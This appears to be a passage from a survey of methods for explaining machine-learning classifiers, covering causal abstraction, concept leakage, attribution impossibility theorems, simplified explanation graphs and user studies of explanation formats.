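A rotation is a simple way of translating activations into variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

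- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- From every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The proof relies on the fact that the activations still identify the input. A flexible enough translation can therefore map them to the value that any algorithm's variable would have for that input. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The match with the algorithm comes from the translation, so the swaps provide no evidence about the network's own steps.

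This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues took an algorithm that completes sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the right name, and matched it to Pythia language models. Flexible translations reached almost perfect interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the task with pairs of objects, flexible translations scored over 80% on untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues measured these scores on inputs they had held back from training, so an ordinary check on new examples of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

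The obvious response is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. In the name task, these scored almost perfectly only on the fully trained model, which is the result a good test should give. But some networks store information non-linearly, and a linear search would miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

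*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear translations can also mislead, by joining causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, such a translation made it seem that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations failed to recover meaningful variables on tasks that needed more flexibility.

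Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the translation gives correct control over the outputs in question. But a good explanation must also predict what the model will do in new circumstances. For example, if researchers find a model's algorithm for comparing prices using dollars, the same internal variables should predict its answers when the prices are in lira. A lookup table built for dollars could not predict those answers.

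Researchers can repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, where a high score would show that the translation is too flexible. They can also test the finished graph on a new kind of input. The objection doesn't apply to the rain classifier, because the program stores the label itself, so nobody has to search for a translation.

### Names and concept leakage

Geiger, Harding and Icard list three conditions for saying that an internal variable represents a property. The variable must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the variable to be wrong. B₂ in the earlier example meets all three. It tracks whether the second pair is equal, the answer depends on it, and if we set it to "different" when the bits are equal, the network gives the wrong answer.

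A variable can meet these conditions and still carry more than its name suggests, as happens with concept leakage in concept bottleneck models. Suppose a model grades arthritis from a single concept score for bone spurs, but the correct grade also depends on whether the joint is narrow. Training could produce these scores:

| Bone spurs | Narrow joint | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 |
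| yes | no | 0.8 |
| no | yes | 0.2 |
| no | no | 0.1 |

The model's score for bone spurs identifies them perfectly with a cut-off of 0.5. The exact score also contains information about the width of the joint, which the part that computes the grade can use. The graph X-ray → bone spurs → grade then has a real variable and two real links, but it doesn't fully explain the grade because it leaves out the width of the joint.

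Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a doctor confirms the bone spurs by changing their score from 0.8 to 1, the grade may rise because the model treats any high spur score as a sign of a narrow joint.

An interchange intervention can detect this. For example, two knees might both have bone spurs, while only one has a narrow joint. If the score represents only bone spurs, copying it from one knee to the other should not change the grade.

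One remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no" for each concept, as the rain classifier does with its label. This prevents the model from passing extra information through the exact score, but may make it less accurate. With many concepts, the model could still encode extra information in which ones it gets wrong. Adding the missing concept to the list is better, if someone can identify it and label the training data for it.

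### Impossibility results for attribution

A shallow explanation avoids most of these problems. Its variables are inputs, which are known to exist and usually have agreed names, so only its links can be wrong. But attributions also have limits, even when the software calculates them correctly.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that, like Shapley Flow, are linear and complete (their attributions add up to the change in the output). SHAP and integrated gradients are two examples. The paper proves that, for any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, such as inferring how a model behaves near a given input.

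For example, let f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x², with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so a complete method must give x an attribution of 1 for both. But if we lower x to 0.9, f falls to 0.9 while g rises to 1.17, so we cannot tell from the attribution whether lowering the input would lower the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer that question. In the example, a single run at 0.9 is enough.

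Adding internal links does not remove the difficulty. Shapley Flow would also assign a credit of 1 to the link from x to the output in both models.

Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to Matryoshka Attribution, their method for learning which components matter. The method ranks components by importance instead of assigning them amounts that must add up. It also directly optimises a goal that the user chooses, which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The theorem therefore does not prove that the method fails, but only tests can show that it succeeds at a given task.

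*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. If wind and pressure nearly always change together, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on wind, and another an equally accurate model that relies mainly on pressure. A ranking that puts one above the other must either change between runs or be wrong about one of the models. The remaining option is to give up completeness and leave the two features tied.

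The theorem matters most to someone who wants to use a model's ranking to draw conclusions about the weather. Someone explaining one fixed model can give up stability and report what that model uses.

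## How much of the chain to show, and what readers do with it

The most complete explanation of a classifier would show its whole computation. In *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) point out that one can construct an exactly equivalent graph of supports and attacks for many neural networks. The graph has no false links and leaves nothing out, but it can be as hard to understand as the network.

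The five-link graph of the rain classifier shows every step and is still readable, but designers have to simplify the graphs of larger models. They can keep only the strongest links, reveal detail in levels, or merge several variables into one, and each method hides different information.

### Keeping the strongest links

When Albini and colleagues show only the top three supporters and attackers from the 73-node graph of their news classifier, they can leave out as many as 14 of its 20 filters.

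Many weak links can outweigh a few strong ones. Suppose the six displayed filters contribute +6, +3, +2, −2, −1 and −1 to the score for "business", a total of +7. If the actual score is 4, the hidden filters must contribute −3. In this method, a node's strength equals its supports minus its attacks, so the software could calculate the missing amount and show it as one extra node. Showing three filters on each side also makes a one-sided prediction look contested, unless the reader compares the sizes of the contributions.

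Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, measure strength by removing evidence. Their network predicts coagulopathy, a disorder in which the blood does not clot properly, in injured patients. They remove one finding at a time, recompute the prediction, and measure the change with the Hellinger distance:

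D(P, Q) = √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ) / √2

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of the target's i-th value with and without the finding. By this measure, a change from 0.90 to 0.91 is larger than one from 0.50 to 0.51.

The software starts with a strict threshold and lowers it until at least half of the findings pass, so whether a finding counts as "significant" depends partly on the other findings. At the lowest setting, a finding can pass if removing it moves the prediction a thousandth of the way back to what it would be with no evidence.

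Removing findings one at a time fails when they can substitute for one another. In the fire alarm example, with smoke and both heat sensors on, we can ignore any one reading and still be certain that the alarm sounds, so each reading has zero impact and the list of significant evidence would be empty. Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't test combinations, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of findings.

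One can also rank whole paths. Sevilla and colleagues show the few strongest factor arguments. They found that longer arguments tend to be weaker, so cutting by strength tends to remove the longest chains first, which makes an explanation more like a shallow one.

### Revealing detail in levels

The scheme of Kyrimi and colleagues has three levels:

1. The first lists the significant findings, divided into those that support the change in the prediction and those that conflict with it.
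2. The second adds intermediate variables near the target and shows how the evidence changed their probabilities.
3. The third shows which findings support or conflict with each of those changes.

The first level alone is a shallow explanation. In one example, a patient has an 11% chance of coagulopathy, which is 14% higher than the average trauma patient's. The first level lists bleeding in the chest among the reasons for the increase and a low lactate reading among the reasons against it. The second level helps explain why the increase is so small. Severe tissue injury is 230% more likely than average, but a normal oxygen supply to the tissues is also 26% more likely, and these presumably have opposite effects on the risk.

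The second level includes only variables in the target's Markov blanket, so in a large network it misses important variables further back. Moving between levels can also confuse readers. One clinician asked why the bleeding was "very important" at the first level but only "partially" supported severe tissue injury at the third. This can happen because the injury score has more than two values, and a finding can make some of them more likely and others less likely.

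Sevilla and colleagues offer an overview mode that reduces a whole argument to one sentence. One such sentence gives an abnormal X-ray and the absence of tuberculosis as reasons to infer lung cancer. The absence of tuberculosis supports cancer only because it rules out another cause of the abnormal X-ray. The overview omits the intermediate variable that would make this clear, "tuberculosis or cancer", and presents the two findings as the same kind of reason.

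### Merging variables

Albini and colleagues treat each filter in their graph of VGG16 as a single node and add up the strengths of its neurons. The sum can hide contributions that cancel. If one neuron contributes +5 and another −5, the merged node has a strength of zero, the same as a node that played no part.

They also left attacks out of this graph for simplicity, so it can show the filters that helped the network recognise an electric guitar, but not any that counted against that answer. Potyka and colleagues suggest clustering as a way to simplify exact graphs of networks, but say it is still unclear how far the merged links would remain correct.

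### Correctness and completeness

Potyka and colleagues call an explanation correct if every effect it shows exists in the model, and complete if it shows every effect in the model. Correctness alone is easy to achieve, since an empty graph shows no false effects.

They consider graphs in which inputs support or attack a class. Whatever the other inputs are, raising an input must always make the class more probable for a support to be correct, and less probable for an attack to be correct. For XOR, raising the first bit raises the output if the second bit is 0 and lowers it if the second bit is 1, and the same is true with the bits swapped. The only correct graph therefore has no links, even though the output depends on both bits.

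A single input can cause the same difficulty. Suppose an anomaly detector computes the probability

P(anomaly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x²))

Raising x makes an anomaly less likely when x is negative and more likely when x is positive, so x is neither a supporter nor an attacker.

The monotonic graphs of Rago and colleagues involve a similar trade-off, since they guarantee their labels but can leave most influences unlabelled.

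One remedy is to add nodes or links that represent several inputs together. Another is to divide an input into ranges, such as "below zero" and "above zero" for the anomaly detector. Narrow ranges make the graph larger, while wide ones can hide or distort an effect. The right boundaries are hard to find in a large neural network, but one can read them directly from an ensemble of decision trees.

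Intermediate variables can also help. The chain classifier predicts OR first and uses it to compute XOR. If the probability at each step rises with the weighted sum of that step's inputs, both bits support OR, OR supports XOR, and both bits attack XOR directly. All five links are correct when we hold the other inputs to each step fixed, while the shallow graph of the same classifier has no links. The reader still has to combine the direct route with the route through OR to work out what changing a bit would do.

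### What the user studies compared

An accurate explanation helps only if it improves readers' understanding of the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether explanations do this. Some kinds have improved users' predictions, while others have had no benefit or have even been associated with worse understanding.

Few studies test whether showing intermediate variables makes a difference. Of those below, only Albini and colleagues compared shallow and non-shallow explanations of the same model. Kyrimi and colleagues and *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) added a non-shallow explanation to a bare prediction. Sevilla and colleagues compared two methods that both show intermediate variables. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared only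 formats.

| Study | Participants analysed | Comparison | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albini and colleagues | 72 | three-level graph, LIME or SHAP | ratings; comprehension tasks for the graph only |
| Kyrimi and colleagues | 16 clinicians | prediction with and without explanation | trust, assessment of patients, planned actions |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 21 | two non-shallow methods and a bare prediction | ratings and preferences |
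| Babakov and colleagues | 88 | prediction, then the same prediction with an explanation | ratings and comments |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | 204 | graph or text | decisions and ratings |
| Deng and colleagues | 240 | direct text or story | answers to causal questions and ratings |

### Deep Argumentative Explanations against LIME and SHAP

Albini and colleagues recruited mostly non-experts through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw a news article, the predicted topic and three explanations: a chart of the topic probabilities, the three-level graph, and the output of either LIME or SHAP. Participants thought the graph gave more insight into the network than LIME (p < 0.004) or SHAP (p < 0.006) did. They trusted it more than SHAP (p < 0.002), but the difference from LIME was not significant (p = 0.32).

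These ratings measure preferences, and an explanation that displays parts of the network will probably seem more insightful about the network whether or not people learn anything from it. The graph also used word clouds, while LIME and SHAP appeared in their standard layouts, so we can't tell whether the intermediate variables caused the difference in ratings.

The comprehension tasks had right answers. Over 97% of the time, participants who saw a filter's word cloud chose a topic that the filter strongly supported. When they had to pick the phrase that best matched a word cloud from four options, they were right 65.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They identified the topic from just the word clouds of its strongest supporter and strongest attacker in over 80% of cases.

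The last result suggests that a severely cut graph can still convey what the network predicted. It doesn't show that readers understood how the network reached its prediction, because someone who knows what business news looks like can match a word cloud to a topic. The network had also classified these articles with over 95% confidence, and they were probably easy for people too. Nobody did these tasks with LIME or SHAP, so there is no evidence that the graph led to better understanding than those methods would have. A more direct test would show two groups the same display, one with the filters and one without, and ask both to predict what the network would do if someone edited the article.

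### Explanations of Bayesian networks

Kyrimi and colleagues gave 16 clinicians ten real cases. Each clinician first assessed every patient without the model, then saw the model's prediction alone for half the cases and the prediction with its explanation for the other half.

The explanation had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.82) or on how useful clinicians found the prediction. They planned the same next steps with or without it. Clinicians who saw the explanation rated the risk higher for patients who had coagulopathy (p = 0.048), but they did not rate it significantly lower for the other patients (p = 0.98). If that second test was one-sided, as the hypothesis suggests, such a high p-value means that the ratings rose instead of falling. In that case, the explanation may have made clinicians more worried about all patients without helping them tell which ones had coagulopathy.

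Kyrimi and colleagues suggest that the clinicians were too experienced, and the standard treatment too fixed, for an explanation to change much. They also chose only cases that the model got right, so the study could not test whether explanations help clinicians notice errors. Participants rated 65.2% of the explanations as clear. They preferred the shallow first level and found the third too complicated, but the study did not test the levels separately.

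Sevilla and colleagues compared this three-level scheme with factor arguments on the Asia network. Their participants were mostly computer scientists and engineers. On a five-point scale for how well an explanation helped them understand the change in probability, factor arguments scored 4.1, a bare statement of the change 3.24 and the three-level scheme 3.15. When asked which explanation helped most, participants chose factor arguments 27 times out of 41. Some did not understand why the three-level scheme had disregarded certain evidence. The study measured whether participants felt they understood the reasoning, not whether they did. *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience*, a 2022 survey of four explanation methods, also measured perceived understanding.

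Babakov and colleagues tested factor arguments with a broader group. They recruited 124 people with at least some college education, taught them the basics of Bayesian networks, and gave them a five-question quiz. They excluded 25 people who got fewer than four answers right, and 11 others for rushed or unsuitable responses. The results therefore describe people who had understood these basics.

In one scenario, a car in an accident had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment cost about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants rated this prediction first, then saw two paths of reasoning behind it. Most agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust.

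Every participant saw the bare prediction first and the explanation second, and rated different statements for each, so the ratings do not measure an improvement. The comments are more informative. Participants asked why some factors were missing from a path and how the software had chosen the paths. Some also found that the text and the diagram didn't match. The text described the effect of one path, such as "weakly" raising the chance of severe damage, while the diagram showed the probability given all the evidence.

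### Graphs, text and stories

Wang, Ma and colleagues studied rationales written by a language model. Such rationales need not describe the computation that produced the model's answer. For some of their puzzles, the researchers picked a wrong answer at random and had the model write a rationale for it. We can therefore learn about presentation from the study, but not about whether showing a model's real intermediate variables helps.

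Participants solved 15 puzzles, either verbal logic problems or visual patterns. For each one, they gave an answer, read a rationale and could then change their answer. Five of the rationales supported a wrong answer. One group saw the rationales as graphs of premises and conclusions, and the other saw the same content as text.

| Difference, graph minus text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
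| Wrong rationales that participants corrected | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Satisfaction, rating | −0.76 | +0.74 |

For verbal puzzles, graphs also made people 14.4 points less likely to follow a wrong rationale. The benefit appeared only on hard puzzles. For visual puzzles, graphs made people 18.6 points more likely to reject a correct answer. For both kinds of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the format that led to worse decisions. Wang, Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study of recommender systems with a similar result. People found graphs more intuitive than lists of important features, but sometimes understood more from text.

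These results give a reason to doubt the ratings in the other studies. If people can prefer the less useful format, a high score for insight or clarity is weak evidence that an explanation improved their understanding.

Deng and colleagues compared direct descriptions of causal graphs with stories about the same graphs. The graphs were teaching examples, such as one about private tutoring and test scores, not explanations of a classifier. Participants answered 91.5% of the questions correctly with the story and 87.9% with the direct text. The difference was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.572), but it was in a secondary one (p = 0.042). Most people got every question right, which left little room for improvement.

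The clearest gain, about nine percentage points, was on questions about total effects, where holding an intermediate variable fixed gives the wrong answer. This suggests that a story can help people follow a chain, but the result was exploratory and based on only two questions.

In a separate study, Deng and colleagues let 24 people switch freely between a graph, direct text and a story. Twenty said they switched when something specific was unclear, such as whether an arrow meant an increase or a decrease. When asked directly, 21 said they wanted detail in layers, on demand or in a display that changed as they worked. This suggests that people prefer to reveal levels on request, but the study did not test whether doing so improves understanding.

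Seventeen participants had trouble with competing paths or wanted to hold some variables fixed. One wanted the system to show how changing one factor would affect another if everything else stayed the same. For a classifier, software can compute this by running the intervention, without adding anything to the graph.
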